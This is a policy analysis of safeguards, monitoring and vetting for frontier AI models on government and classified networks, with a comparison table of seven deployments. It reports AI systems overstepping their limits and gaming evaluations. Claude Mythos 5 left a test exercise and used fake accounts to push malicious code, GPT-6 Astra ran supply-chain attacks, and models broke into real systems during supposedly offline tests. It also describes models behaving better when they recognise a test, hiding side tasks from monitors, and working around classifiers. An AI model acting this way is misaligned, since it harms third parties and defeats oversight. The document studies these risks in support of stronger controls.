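Laboratories' commercial safety claims rarely show what a model could do if its safeguards failed. AISI measured this for cyberattacks in a test published on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that took five months to build and had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe the public service.

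| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. The attack was easier because no defenders were trying to stop the models and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A well-staffed security team might have caught them.

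These figures make it possible to estimate how good the safeguards need to be. Suppose an attacker can afford 100 attempts, which would cost $16,800 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, and that any attempt the filter misses succeeds. If the filter independently stops 99 per cent of attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If the provider closes the account after the first blocked attempt, the attacker succeeds only if the first attempt gets through, so the chance falls to 1 per cent. Even a filter that stops 99 per cent of attempts therefore needs someone who notices the attempts and can cut off access, and on an air-gapped network only the customer can do that.

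Using older models has so far given agencies some accidental protection. Azure Government, for instance, got GPT-5.6 in September but not GPT-6 Astra. A missing control matters less when the model is from the generation that failed every attempt in AISI's test. Faster delivery removes this protection. If the Pentagon met its 30-day target, GPT-6.2 Astra would arrive before the end of December, and controls adequate for GPT-5.6 might not be adequate for it.

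### Tests that a model recognizes

Evidence from the laboratory's own service also has a weakness that remains when the evidence is applied to restricted systems. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one AISI test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

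Evidence that a model considered whether it was being tested does not prove that it changed its behaviour. Anthropic has a more direct measure, in which an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity and a judge decides whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the judge found such an influence in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether those choices made the model look safer than it is, or by how much.

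In an experiment on an earlier Claude model, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to test awareness and repeated its safety checks. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the results, the model then cooperated more with human misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. It still misbehaved less than two older models did without the suppression. Published refusal rates are therefore probably too high, though the experiment does not suggest that they are worthless.

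AISI is similarly cautious about its tests of whether models sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants at an AI laboratory in simulated scenarios, and studied whether the models could tell these scenarios from real use. In later tests of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at sabotage but could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognized they were being tested.

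Nobody has published a study of whether models behave the same way on classified networks as they do in tests. Real intelligence documents may look nothing like test material, so a model that is careful in tests might be less careful with them. A model might also mistake an isolated network with invented-sounding code names for a simulation and behave as if its actions had no consequences.

An agency could rely less on tests and more on monitoring, but monitoring is getting harder too. A common method uses one language model to review another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning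 and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. If an agency installs a new model every month but keeps last year's monitor, it will probably detect less misbehavior with each new model.

### Do vetted users need fewer controls?

Officials on a classified network have passed background checks, log in under their own names and can go to prison for misusing what they see. It is reasonable to ask why they should face filters designed for anonymous users, especially when those filters block legitimate work. The strength of this objection depends on the risk in question.

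The case for relaxing a model's safeguards in restricted systems is strongest where the concern is misuse by outsiders. Most criminals and foreign agents cannot get an account on a Secret network, so the network prevents much of the misuse that filters and account monitoring are meant to prevent on a public service. A stolen account remains a danger, but conventional security is designed to deal with that. An agency can sensibly let a counterterrorism analyst ask questions about explosives that a commercial service would refuse to answer.

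The argument is weaker for misuse by insiders. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to use its models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that one of those models was Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks without filters to block biological misuse. Government clearance is much stricter than a vendor's hiring process, so the risk from officials is lower than this case implies. But vetting failed, and Anthropic found out from an outside tip. It then contained the problem within 90 minutes, which a laboratory could not do on a classified network.

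Vetted analysts can believe a false answer as easily as anyone else. Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gives more correct answers and more wrong ones. Accuracy checks and training for the people who read the answers are therefore as necessary on a Secret network as in a commercial office.

The objection applies least to harmful actions by agents, because the user may have asked for something proper. In an AISI cybersecurity exercise, government specialists, who are about as well vetted as users can be, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. They had turned off its cyber safeguards and left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. It used fake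 accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The problem extends beyond one laboratory. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's model creating false identities and adding malicious code to simulated open-source projects. Newer Claude models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

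An air gap would have kept these agents off the public internet but would not have protected other systems on the same network, which may matter most in a government setting. People can also be wrong about whether a system is isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases, and the company later widened the search to about 481 million.

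Rare misbehaviour is easy to miss without this kind of record. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of responses, which could still mean almost 1,000 cases in ten million responses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that an earlier model's most worrying behaviour also appeared only during monitored internal use. It recommends introducing models in stages, monitoring them live and reauthorizing them repeatedly.

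Vetting is therefore a good reason to relax some filters for people whose work requires it, but not to drop monitoring, accuracy checks or limits on what agents can access. A government that loosens a model's refusals needs these other controls more, because the model will refuse fewer dangerous requests.

### The seven deployments compared

In the table, "reduced" means a control exists in a weaker form than in the commercial service. "Left to the customer" means the agency must install, configure or operate the control itself. A promised control counts as unknown if there is no public evidence that it was delivered.

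| Deployment | Trained refusals | Content filters | Provider monitoring | Customer oversight tools | Updates and withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Government | Present | Present | Reduced until at least November 2025, then unknown | Tracing present, agent evaluation unknown | Present, but replacement models arrive late |
| Azure Secret and Top Secret | Presumably present | Available to customers, default unknown | Unknown, probably left to the customer | Unknown | Unknown |
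| Bedrock in GovCloud | Present | Left to the customer | Present in part, varies by model | Late but approved with the main models, reduced for GPT-5.6 Terra | Present |
| Claude Gov on classified networks | Reduced | Reduced to risk scores | Left to the customer | Risk scores present, their use unknown | Left to the customer |
| OpenAI's classified agreement | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
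| GenAI.mil | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, user training late | Unknown |
| Foundry Local, disconnected | Present, depending on the model | Left to the customer | Left to the customer | Left to the customer | Left to the customer |
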